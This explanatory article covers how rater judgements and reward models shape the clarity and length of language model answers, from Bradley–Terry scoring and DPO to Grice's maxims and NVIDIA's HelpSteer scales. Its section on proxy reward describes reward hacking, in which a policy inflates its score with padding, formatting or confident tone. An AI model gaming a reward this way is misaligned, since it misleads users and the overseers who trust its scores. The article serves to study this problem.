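# Clarity and concision as criteria for raters and reward models

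## How do judgements of answers become a training signal?

A large language model is first trained on a vast body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This training alone does not make it good at answering questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant breeding and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

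Much of that further training relies on people, or other language models standing in for them, comparing alternative answers to the same question and recording which is better. The model then learns to produce answers like the preferred ones. This method is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody has a formula for a clear answer, or for one of the right length, so models learn these qualities in large part from such comparisons. They can also learn padding, needless bullet points and unjustified confidence this way.

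Lambert divides the process into three steps. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, until it answers reliably. They then collect comparisons of answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the first model, now called the policy, so that its answers score higher.

### From a rater's screen to a score

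Suppose a user asks a model how long to boil an egg until the yolk is firm, and the model writes two answers. Answer A is to boil the egg for ten minutes, then put it in cold water. Answer B gives the same time under a heading, with a bulleted list on egg sizes, altitude and storage. A rater, a person who scores or compares answers under written instructions, reads both and picks one.

Raters often do more than pick the better answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) shows the screen that OpenAI's raters used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They scored each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality and filled in a set of labels, including one for failing to follow the instruction. They then ranked all the answers to the prompt, and the instructions encouraged ties where two seemed equally good. According to Lambert, each prompt came with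 four to nine answers. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

Most of this detail is dropped before training. Anthropic's early raters marked how strongly they preferred one answer on an eight-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which answer they preferred. Meta's Llama 2 team used the strength of preference to set a margin by which the better answer's score should exceed the other's. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing its benefit shrink at larger scale. Each record usually keeps only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and a large collection of these records is called preference data. Lambert points out that "chosen" means only better than the alternative on the screen, so both answers may be wrong.

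The records are also noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, the researchers tried the rating task themselves and agreed with one another about 60% of the time when picking one of four answers. That is well above the 25% expected from random picks, but they still often disagreed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists time pressure, cultural context and the wording of the instructions as other influences on a rater's choice.

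To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap between the scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 0.2 gives the higher-scoring answer a 55% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another. Scores of 1.4 and 1.2 give the same prediction as scores of 101.4 and 101.2.

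The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with one small extra layer. It takes the prompt and the whole answer as input and outputs one number. For each pair of answers, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. Suppose the rater chose the elaborate egg answer, B. If the model scores B 0.2 points above A, the loss is 0.60; if it scores B 2 points below A, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all pairs, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

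*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, with a score that stands for whatever aspects of an answer the rater was using on the examples at hand. The model's scores cannot reproduce cyclic preferences, where raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as a reason for looking beyond single scores.

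### Which answer won, but not why

The record of the egg comparison includes only B's win, not the rater's reason for choosing it. The rater may have valued the note on altitude, liked the heading, or taken the length as a sign of care. The reward model learns to predict winners from many such records, and any feature that correlates with winning will help it do so.

If the more accurate answer wins in all of ten thousand pairs and is also always the longer one, a reward model that tracks accuracy and one that counts words fit the data equally well. More pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that many reward functions explain the same preference data, however large the sample, and that a spurious feature can look exactly like a relevant one. In practice, the more accurate answer is not the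 longer one in some pairs, and only those pairs carry information about which of the two features matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that when every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may similarly teach a preference about format but nothing about subtle truthfulness.

A different problem arises when the raters themselves favour surface features. If they pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, a well-fitted reward model will score the longer answer 0.2 higher, which correctly predicts the raters' choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a labeller may also reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. More comparisons in which accuracy and length favour different answers would help the model distinguish the two, but would not remove a preference that the raters really have. Developers can also ask raters for reasons or for marks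 on single passages. Lambert mentions methods that learn from both, but they make data collection more complicated, and plain comparisons remain the common form of feedback.

### From a score to a changed model

With a reward model in hand, the obvious step is to train the policy for the highest score it can get. Developers add a brake, because the reward model has only seen answers of certain kinds and its scores are unreliable elsewhere. Write q(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, and p(y) for the probability under the policy in training. The objective is then to maximise

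(average reward of the policy's answers) − β × KL(p ‖ q)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over the answers that the policy gives. It is zero while the policy matches the starting model and grows as the policy moves towards answers that the starting model would rarely produce. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from settling on a single high-scoring answer.

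This objective has an exact solution:

p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In the best policy, each answer's probability is its starting probability times exp(r(y)/β), divided by Z, the sum of these products over all answers. Substituting the definition of Z turns the objective into a constant minus β times the divergence between the policy and this distribution. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when the policy equals this distribution.

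The number β sets the penalty, in units of reward, for departing from the starting model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting model gives the plain one 90% of the time and the elaborate one 10%, and the reward model scores the elaborate one one point higher. With β = 1, the solution multiplies the elaborate answer's weight by 2.7 relative to the plain one, and its share rises to 23%. With β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4 and the share is 45%. With β = 0.25, the factor is 55 and the share is 86%. The smaller β is, the further the same difference in score moves the policy from the starting model.

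The size of the scores therefore matters as well as their order. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models can thus rank every pair the same way and still lead to different policies.

No one can compute Z directly for a real model, since it sums over every possible answer, so training approaches the solution by trial and error. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the program subtracts the penalty. An update to the policy's parameters then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The standard algorithm for this update is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses an additional model to estimate the expected reward and treats an answer as good only if its reward exceeds that estimate.

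### Other routes from judgement to model

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs less computation to get its point of comparison. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average. If four answers score 3, 2, 2 and 1, the update makes the first more likely and the last less likely, while the middle two have no effect because their scores equal the average. The scores can come from a reward model or any other source.

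Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. It runs the exact solution backwards. Taking logarithms gives

r(y) = β log(p(y)/q(y)) + β log Z

and because Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The Bradley–Terry probability then depends only on the policy and the starting model, and developers can train the policy on the pairs themselves. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order. The reward has become implicit, but whatever tipped the raters' choices still gets through: Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found DPO answers about twice as long, on average, as those in preference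 data with only a small lean towards length.

In best-of-n, the policy generates n answers and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. The policy isn't trained, so the method also quickly shows what kinds of answers the reward model scores highly.

Judgements can also come from an AI judge, a language model prompted to score or compare answers in place of a person. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt that instructs the judge to assess qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail impartially, and to ignore length. AI judges are cheap and fast, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the policy then learns another model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots. A rubric breaks the judgement into separately checked criteria and combines the results into one score. For mathematics and code, a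 program can often check the final answer or run the tests, but no comparable program can check whether a reader will understand an explanation.

### Proxy reward and reward hacking

In all these variants, training raises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality the developers want. Wang and colleagues write the true objective and the proxy as two functions of prompt and answer, and call the difference between them the proxy gap. Reward hacking happens when training exploits this gap, so that the proxy reward goes up while the intended quality stays flat or falls. (A stricter formal definition, by Skalse and others, requires a fall.) Reward hacking requires no cunning. If answers with headings and lists tended to win in the preference data, a model can easily score higher by adding them to every answer, including the one about the egg.

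Lambert writes that quality typically improves along with the proxy score for a while, then levels off and declines as the score keeps rising. This differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Here the policy earns higher scores on new prompts too, but the score no longer measures what it was meant to measure.

Anthropic researchers observed the divergence in 2022 by splitting a preference dataset in half and fitting a reward model to each part. They trained a policy against one reward model and tracked its score on the other. The gains carried over until roughly 150,000 training samples, then did so less and less. This comparison can only expose errors that the two halves do not share, so it can miss biases about length and formatting. If the raters behind both halves favour long answers, both reward models will too,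 and their scores will rise together as the answers grow. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* raised the same worry about human raters in 2019. The researchers called it perilous to evaluate a model with the raters whose choices had trained it, because a good result shows only that training matched those raters' judgements, not that the judgements captured what anyone cared about.

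## What do clarity, brevity and orderliness mean, precisely enough to judge?

A rater who prefers the plain egg answer to the elaborate one needs a reason that other raters could apply to other answers. "It's clearer" and "it's more concise" are too vague, because two careful readers can disagree about whether a note on egg storage is padding. Many attempts to be more exact start from a philosopher's short list of rules for human conversation.

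### Grice's maxims

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, wanted to explain how people convey more than their words literally mean. He observed that talk is usually cooperative, in that people expect each contribution to suit the purpose of the exchange at that point. He divided this expectation into maxims under four headings. Quality requires speakers to say only what they believe and have evidence for, and Relation requires them to be relevant. Quantity requires them to give as much information as the exchange currently needs, and no more. Manner covers how they say it, which should be brief, orderly, and free of obscurity and ambiguity.

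Grice illustrated his maxim of Quantity with the example of mending a car. If he needs four screws, he expects his helper to hand him four, not two or six. He was less sure that the maxim needed a rule against giving too much information, since the excess might only waste time and the maxim of relevance might already rule it out. But extra information can also confuse people by raising side issues, or mislead those who assume it is there for a reason. If an answer says to boil an egg for ten minutes and then adds a paragraph on altitude, a cook may wonder whether ten minutes is right for her kitchen. Even so, Grice thought that a long-winded speaker deserves milder criticism than one who says something he believes to be false.

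Quantity and Manner both discourage long answers, but an answer can break one rule while obeying the other. Suppose a cook asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. "The period of time for which you should boil the egg is ten minutes" breaks Manner because it gives the right information in too many words, and it needs rewriting. "Ten minutes, or six for a soft yolk; boiled eggs keep for a week in the fridge" wastes few words but breaks Quantity, and the soft-yolk time and storage advice should be cut because the cook didn't ask for them.

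Brevity can also conflict with giving enough information. The answer "ten minutes" is brief, but it leaves open whether to start timing when the egg goes in or when the water boils, and settling that takes more words. (Grice's own example is a clash between Quantity and Quality, where a speaker can't give as much information as the exchange requires without going beyond the evidence.) Grice's wording softens the conflict between brevity and information, because he explains "be brief" as avoiding unnecessary prolixity, and words the listener needs are not unnecessary, but the conflict returns if someone reads "brief" as "short".

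### Making brevity computable

Programmers can't write a rule against unnecessary words without defining "unnecessary". *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* (Dale and Reiter, 1994) compares several definitions for the task of describing an object so that a listener can pick it out from the others in view. A description lists attributes such as type, size and colour. It works if the intended object has all of them and each of the other objects (the distractors) lacks at least one. For a small black dog beside a large white dog and a small black cat, "the black dog" works because "black" rules out the white dog and "dog" rules out the cat.

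The literal reading of "be brief", which they call full brevity, is to use the fewest attributes that work. A program can find that description by trying every single attribute, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on. With a attributes available and k needed, it may have to check

C(a, 1) + C(a, 2) + … + C(a, k)

descriptions, where C(a, i) is the number of ways to choose i attributes out of a. That is 175 descriptions for three attributes out of ten, over 6,000 for four out of 20, and over two million for five out of 50. The problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as the problem grows.

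Under the greedy reading, a program builds a description by adding, at each step, the attribute that rules out the most remaining distractors. This is much faster, but the result can be longer than necessary. Dale and Reiter give an example with seven cups, where the target is large, red and plastic. "Plastic" rules out four of the other six cups, while "large" and "red" rule out only three each, so the program picks "plastic" first. Of the two distractors left, one is small and the other is blue, so the program has to add both "large" and "red". The result is "the large red plastic cup", although "the large red cup" would have worked.

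Local brevity starts with a description that identifies the right thing, then shortens the description step by step. The program drops any attribute it doesn't need and replaces several attributes with one when it can. For example, "the sleeping female dog" becomes "the small dog" if that dog is the only small one. The program stops when neither change is possible.

Dale and Reiter preferred a fourth procedure, the incremental algorithm, which has no explicit rule about brevity. It goes through the attributes in a fixed order and adds each one that rules out at least one remaining distractor. It stops when no distractors remain, and never removes an attribute it has added. It is faster because it doesn't search for the best attribute to add each time. With 20 attributes, 50 distractors and a final description of four attributes, it takes about 200 steps, while the greedy and local methods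 take about 4,000.

Speed was only one reason for preferring the incremental algorithm, which can also reproduce the redundancy in people's descriptions. In experiments, people who see a white bird, a black cup and a white cup generally say "the white bird", though "the bird" would be enough. Eye-tracking suggests this may be because speakers start talking before they have looked at every object. If colour comes first in its list, the algorithm also produces "the white bird", since it adds "white" to rule out the black cup, then "bird" to rule out the white one. The extra word may help listeners if they can spot a colour faster than a kind of animal.

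Dale and Reiter considered the objection that a program should aim for what listeners understand rather than what speakers say. They replied that if people manage without the shortest description, finding it may not be worth the computation. They also suggested that listeners may look for hidden meaning in phrasing they don't expect, so an unusually short description could mislead them. They were cautious about the evidence, since people may speak differently outside the laboratory.

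Dale and Reiter, in *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, later argued that the maxims describe good conversation after the fact and shouldn't serve as instructions. A program with a list of goals will give enough information, because otherwise a goal would remain unmet, and no goal requires it to add more. Read strictly, "no more informative than is required" forbids every unnecessary word. Dale and Reiter preferred a looser reading, which only forbids going out of one's way to add information that nobody needs, and they summed up the maxims as a rule against including elements that serve no purpose.

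This suggests that raters could judge an answer by asking what each part does for the reader. In "sit by the newly painted table", the listener may not need "newly painted" to find the table, but it helps her avoid touching wet paint. The test is harder to apply to a whole answer, because nobody can list a reader's goals as completely as a programmer can list the attributes of a cup. Dale and Reiter left open whether their argument extends beyond descriptions of objects.

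### The maxims applied to assistants

In *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in*, a survey of chatbot research up to 2022, Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen (2023) applied Grice's maxims to whole replies, translating Manner into fluency and Quantity into informativity. They estimate fluency from the probability that a language model gives to a reply, ignoring the conversation. A reply is uninformative if it would fit almost any conversation, as "I don't know" does, or if it repeats what the other person just said. These measures omit much of what Grice had in mind, including whether the reader can understand a fluent reply and whether a specific, original reply is much longer than it should be.

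Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, stayed closer to Grice. They reworded his maxims for AI assistants and added two, on avoiding harm and on being open about one's limits. Their version of Quantity requires enough information without unnecessary detail. Manner requires a clear, unambiguous and well-organised answer in language that suits the reader's level of understanding. They dropped "Be brief", although they explain that Manner also concerns how efficiently an answer conveys its information. In one of their examples, a traveller wants to know how much it snows in New York in December. An average of 4 to 6 inches, with a reminder to check the forecast, is about the right amount of information, while "You might see some snow" gives too little and a paragraph on record winters and the city's snow-removal budget gives too much.

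Miehling and colleagues then tested how well language models could apply these rules. Three models labelled 1,000 conversations, and two of the researchers labelled 50 of them by hand for comparison. Llama 3 70B's labels were most accurate on harm and least accurate on whether the language suited the reader. It also mixed up the criteria. In one conversation, a user asked which wires to cut to "mess with" a car's engine, and the assistant answered. The model marked this harmful but relevant answer as off topic because the assistant shouldn't have given such instructions. An AI judge can therefore let one criterion affect its judgement of another even when asked about each separately, though 50 conversations are too few to measure the problem precisely.

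In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) applied the original four maxims on a much larger scale. They collected about 376,000 questions from Reddit, had three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answer them, and used Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The judge gave each answer a yes-or-no label for each maxim. To pass on Manner, an answer had to be easy to understand, unambiguous, concise and well organised. The judge didn't check facts, so Quality meant that an answer explained itself and seemed reliable.

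The answers did well on Quality but tended to be wordy. Google's Gemma 3 12B followed the maxims most often. It came clearly first for Quantity in 19 of the 21 combinations of country and topic, and for Manner in 19. Rankings on these two labels sometimes differed sharply, which a single overall score would have hidden. On health questions from Indian forums, Gemma ranked first for Quantity and last for Manner, and Llama 3.1 8B the reverse.

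The judge's labels are rough. Two people checked its labels on 150 answers and accepted 71% and 82% of them for Quantity, 71% and 84% for Manner, and only 51% and 73% for Relation. They saw each label before deciding whether it was correct, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Pawar and colleagues also warn that communities differ in how much they value directness and brevity, and therefore compare the models only within each country.

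A yes-or-no label also omits information that a developer would need to improve the answers. The instructions for Quantity distinguish between leaving out something critical and including unnecessary details, but the label treats both as violations, so it doesn't show whether an answer should be longer or shorter. A failure on Manner could mean jargon, ambiguity, wordiness or poor order, which also need different fixes.

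### Length, needless content, density, formatting and difficulty

A rater who calls an answer "too long" or "unclear" may have any of five properties in mind. For example, the answer "Boil the egg for ten minutes, then put it in cold water" is 12 words long. Adding "At high altitude, boil it for longer" makes it longer, but whether the addition is needless content depends on where the cook lives.

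Information density is the amount of information per word. Starting the answer with "It is important to note that you should" lowers the density by adding eight words and no information. A compact list of storage times would be dense, but someone about to eat the egg wouldn't need it.

Formatting can change while the words stay the same, for example when the two steps become bullet points. It differs from orderliness because a neat list can still give the steps in the wrong order. The difficulty of the language can also change on its own. "Subject the egg to ebullition for ten minutes, then immerse it in cold water" has the same content and only two more words, but many readers would have to look up "ebullition".

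A program can easily count words, headings and bullets. For difficulty of language, researchers have long used readability formulas. One of the best known is Rudolf Flesch's reading-ease score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. A score above 90 counts as very easy, and one between 30 and 50 as difficult. Flesch intended the formula for longer passages, but two sentences are enough to show how it works. Both are about Git, a program that software developers use to save successive versions of their files. Each saved version is called a commit.

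"Reset the head to its parent but keep the tree" has 10 words and 12 syllables. Its Flesch reading ease score is 206.8 − 10.2 − 101.5 = 95, which is very easy. "Remove the latest commit from the history without altering your files" has 11 words and 19 syllables. Its score is 206.8 − 11.2 − 146.1 = 50, near the top of the difficult range.

The two sentences describe the same operation, and a beginner would find the "difficult" one much clearer. In Git, the head is the commit the user is on, its parent is the commit before it, and the tree is the set of files. The formula gives the jargon a high score because the words are short. Reversing the word order of either sentence would not change its score. Some formulas, such as Dale–Chall, instead count words missing from a list of familiar ones. That would catch "ebullition", but not "head" and "tree", which are familiar words with unfamiliar meanings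 here. No readability formula can detect whether an answer has left out something important.

### One question, three answers

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "How do I undo my last git commit?" A padded answer might be:

> Great question! Undoing a commit is something every developer needs to do at some point, and Git offers several powerful ways to do it. Git is a version control system that records snapshots of your project. To undo your last commit, you can use the `git reset` command. Specifically, you should run `git reset --soft HEAD~1`. This command will undo your last commit while keeping your changes. In summary, `git reset --soft HEAD~1` is a simple and effective way to undo your most recent commit.

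A good short answer is:

> `git reset --soft HEAD~1` removes the last commit but keeps its changes, ready to commit again. If you have already pushed the commit, the command to use is `git revert HEAD`, which adds a new commit that reverses it.

A terse answer is:

> `git reset --hard HEAD~1`

The padded answer is accurate, uses simple language and gives a command that is safe for the user's files. But the praise and the definition of Git are unnecessary, and the closing summary repeats what the reader has just learned. The order is also poor, because 52 words come before the full command. Deleting the first three sentences and the last one would cut the answer from 85 words to 31 without losing anything the user needs.

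The short answer, at 37 words, is longer than the trimmed version of the padded one because it covers a case that the padded answer omits. Pushing a commit sends it to a shared copy of the project, where other people may already be building on it. Removing such a commit from one's own history can cause trouble for them, so a new commit that reverses it is safer. A rater who simply preferred fewer words would choose the trimmed answer, which lacks this advice.

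The terse, four-word answer undoes the commit, but a hard reset also removes the commit's changes from the user's files, along with any uncommitted edits to tracked files. Someone who knows Git well can usually recover the committed work for a while, but the uncommitted edits may be gone for good. The answer is brief and relevant but doesn't give enough information. Adding "This also deletes the changes in that commit and any uncommitted edits" would at least triple its length and greatly improve it. Like "newly painted", the warning serves a purpose even though the user didn't ask for it.

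These judgements assume a user who works with Git but doesn't know its reset options. Some of them change with the reader:

| Part of an answer | For a novice | For an expert |
|---|---|---|
| No warning about the hard reset | Serious omission | Harmless, since an expert knows what it does |
| The word "pushed" without an explanation | Obscure | Clear |
| The note that a soft reset keeps the changes | Necessary | Needless |
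| The praise and closing summary | Needless | Needless |

A novice might need the short answer plus a few words on what pushing means. An expert who has only forgotten the syntax might need just `git reset --soft HEAD~1`, which is as short as the terse answer. For this reader, the short answer contains more than necessary.

Raters often have to judge an answer without knowing who asked. The question provides some evidence, because an expert is less likely to ask how to undo a commit. An expert loses a few seconds reading an unnecessary warning, while a novice who doesn't get one may lose an afternoon's work, so it makes sense to require the warning unless the conversation shows that the user doesn't need it. Two raters who imagine different readers can still disagree about the same answer without either making a mistake, so their instructions need to specify the reader.

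## How have these criteria been written into instructions for raters?

In an early OpenAI project on summaries, the raters liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried again with more careful instructions. They wrote down what they meant by a good summary, trained raters on shared examples and answered their questions in a chat room.

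### OpenAI's summaries and its first assistant

Raters compared two summaries of a Reddit post, each meant to be under 48 tokens, using a list of six qualities: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. A clear summary was "reader-friendly" and expressed its ideas clearly. A concise one was "short and to-the-point", which merges two properties, since a short summary can still include irrelevant detail. Qualities higher on the list generally counted for more, and concision was fifth. The researchers gave raters no firm rule for weighing the qualities against each other and expected them to learn this through practice and feedback.

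Before reading the post, each rater also wrote down what the summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a rater who already knew the story might have missed. Having raters write down their interpretation comes closer to testing clarity than asking them whether a text is clear, because it shows what they understood.

The researchers also had raters score summaries from 1 to 7 on four scales, with descriptions of what 1, 4 and 7 meant. Coherence was how easy the summary was to understand on its own, accuracy was whether its statements matched the post, coverage was how much of the important information it included, and the fourth scale was overall quality. No scale measured concision, so a needless detail could lower a summary's score only on overall quality, whereas leaving out something important lowered its coverage score. Across models, coverage correlated closely with overall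 quality, while every model scored well on coherence.

The trained models also wrote longer summaries than people had, so Stiennon and colleagues checked how much of their success came from length. They fitted a statistical model to the raters' choices, which in simplified form is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a − b + c × log(length of A / length of B))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two systems that wrote the summaries, and c is the effect of length. The last term is zero when the summaries are equally long. With this correction, raters' preference for the largest model's summaries over human-written ones fell by about five points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over a model of the same size trained only on example summaries. The correction may be too harsh, because it also removes the advantage a longer summary can gain by including something the reader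 needs.

The researchers asked people to improve some summaries, and other raters then chose between the old and new versions without knowing which was which. Raters preferred the new version 76% of the time when it was shorter and 89% of the time when it was longer. The larger reward model also preferred 89% of the longer improvements, but only 66% of the shorter ones. In this small test, the reward model captured only part of the raters' preference for concision.

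Two years later, OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT had to cover almost any request. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, raters judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. The examples of helpful behaviour included "writing in clear language", "not giving overly long or rambling answers" and not repeating information from the question, but the instructions did not define "overly long". The published rating screen had yes-or-no labels for problems such as harmful advice and sexual content but none for length or clarity, so raters could penalise padding only through the overall score and the ranking.

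These instructions come from the final evaluations, in which truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness. When raters labelled the training data, they prioritized helpfulness. The researchers also revised the instructions during the project. All 19 raters who replied to a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but two raters who both find "overly long" clear can still disagree about which responses are too long.

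Developers also publish general standards for their models' behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Any request for direct or concise answers in these documents is evidence of what the developer wants, but it doesn't show which instructions raters received, how much weight they gave to concision when it conflicted with other criteria, or whether they agreed with one another. Answering those questions requires the rating instructions and the ratings themselves.

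### NVIDIA's five scales

In *HelpSteer*, which describes an NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) worried that a model may learn to prefer long answers for their length if raters only say which answer is more helpful. They therefore had about 200 raters in the United States score answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The raters first had to complete a training course and a test with 35 sample answers.

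An answer scored 0 for helpfulness if it missed the essence of what the user wanted, and 4 if it fully matched the spirit of the request. Correctness covered omissions as well as errors, so a score of 4 required that no necessary detail was missing. Complexity ran from language that children could understand to the professional language of a lawyer or doctor. The remaining two scales come closest to clarity and concision:

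| Score | Coherence | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomprehensible | Succinct: "the most concise it can be" |
| 1 | Mostly hard to follow | Pretty short, but some words or details could still go |
| 2 | A little unclear, with some confusing or contradictory parts | Average length: adequate for a full answer |
| 3 | Mostly clear, with one or two confusing places | Moderately long, but not yet fully detailed or rambling |
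| 4 | Perfectly clear and consistent | Verbose: particularly long, wordy or detailed for the request |

Neither scale measures needless content separately. The general definition of coherence excludes "redundant or repeated information", but the descriptions of the five scores mention only confusion, contradiction and poor flow. A rater following these descriptions could give a 4 to a clear answer that made every point twice. On the verbosity scale, an answer can score 4 for either "repetition and incoherency" or "rich and insightful detail".

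Verbosity in HelpSteer therefore measures how much a response says relative to what the user asked for. Raters learned that "yes" is a succinct answer to a yes-or-no question, and that "yes" followed by a restatement and an explanation is a verbose one. Two answers of the same length could get different scores if the questions called for different amounts of detail. This is more sensible than counting words, but neither a high nor a low score is good in itself.

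In one example that the raters studied, the user wants a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. The least verbose answer is the worst. It just copies the opening sentence, and it gets 1 for verbosity and 0 for helpfulness. The other two answers mention the link to eye damage and the role of screens, and both get 2 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness. For a yes-or-no question, though, an answer with a verbosity of 0 might be the best one.

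NVIDIA's researchers used the scores in SteerLM, a method that trains a model to write answers that match requested scores. At first, they requested 4 by default for all five attributes, including verbosity. With the next dataset, HelpSteer2, they got better results by requesting 2 for verbosity and complexity. Answers in HelpSteer2 were about three times as long on average as those in the earlier dataset, so a verbosity score of 4 now meant a much longer answer.

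### From five scores to one reward

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) changed the rating procedure more than the scales. At least three raters scored each answer, up from one in *HelpSteer*. They scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other, which helped them keep the scores in proportion. If the raters' helpfulness scores for an answer differed by more than two points, two more raters scored it. The researchers also worked with the company that supplied the raters to settle unclear cases, such as whether raters should consider earlier parts of a conversation when scoring coherence.

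They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The researchers used a version that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between scores of 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1. For each attribute, the table shows the agreement in HelpSteer2, the correlation with helpfulness in the two datasets, and the weight the researchers gave it when combining the scores into one reward.

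| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | – | – | 0.65 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0 |

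Raters agreed least about coherence, the scale closest to clarity. This may be partly because nearly all the answers were fairly clear, with an average score of 3.6 out of 4. When scores bunch like this, chance agreement is high, and a few differences between 3 and 4 can lower kappa a lot. But if raters can't agree on which of two fairly clear answers is clearer, a reward model can learn little about clarity from their ratings.

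The final figures also partly reflect selection. The researchers kept the three raters who agreed most and dropped samples where the remaining helpfulness scores were still more than two points apart. In all, they and the supplier discarded about half of the ratings. This makes the training data cleaner, but an agreement of 0.79 on the remaining data doesn't mean that ordinary raters agree that well. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, found that their reward models generally got worse when they left out uncertain judgements or the raters who agreed least with the others.

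The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06. Wang and colleagues concluded that raters were paying less attention to verbosity when they judged helpfulness. That may be right, but the correlation could also be near zero because raters preferred a moderate amount of detail. If answers with verbosity scores of 0, 2 and 4 get helpfulness scores of 1, 4 and 1, the correlation is exactly zero, even though the raters strongly dislike both extremes. The average verbosity in HelpSteer2 was 2.0, the middle of the scale, so such a pattern could easily go unnoticed in the data.

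To train a policy, the researchers combined the scores as follows:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones in RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Verbosity has no weight, so detail doesn't directly raise or lower the reward. An answer with 4 on all three remaining scales gets 7.6. If it repeats itself and a rater takes one point off coherence, it gets 7.15. If it instead omits a necessary detail and loses a point on both correctness and helpfulness, it gets 6.15. In this example, omission lowers the reward about three times as much as repetition, and repetition doesn't lower it at all if the rater counts it only as verbosity.

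Even so, training with this reward using PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, didn't make the answers longer. They averaged 1,514 characters before training and 1,497 afterwards. The run lasted only 64 steps and wasn't compared with one whose reward included verbosity, so this doesn't prove that the separate scales kept the answers from getting longer.

### From scores to comparisons with reasons

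After scoring the two answers, HelpSteer2's raters also compared them directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) published these comparisons. Raters chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked both answers as invalid. They couldn't declare a tie, and they had to explain their choice in writing.

The comparisons largely matched the earlier scores. The correlation between a rater panel's preference and the difference in helpfulness scores was 0.90, though raters gave both in the same sitting, so one judgement may have shaped the other. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that comparisons pick up finer differences than a five-point scale, but it could also reflect a shared taste for some surface feature.

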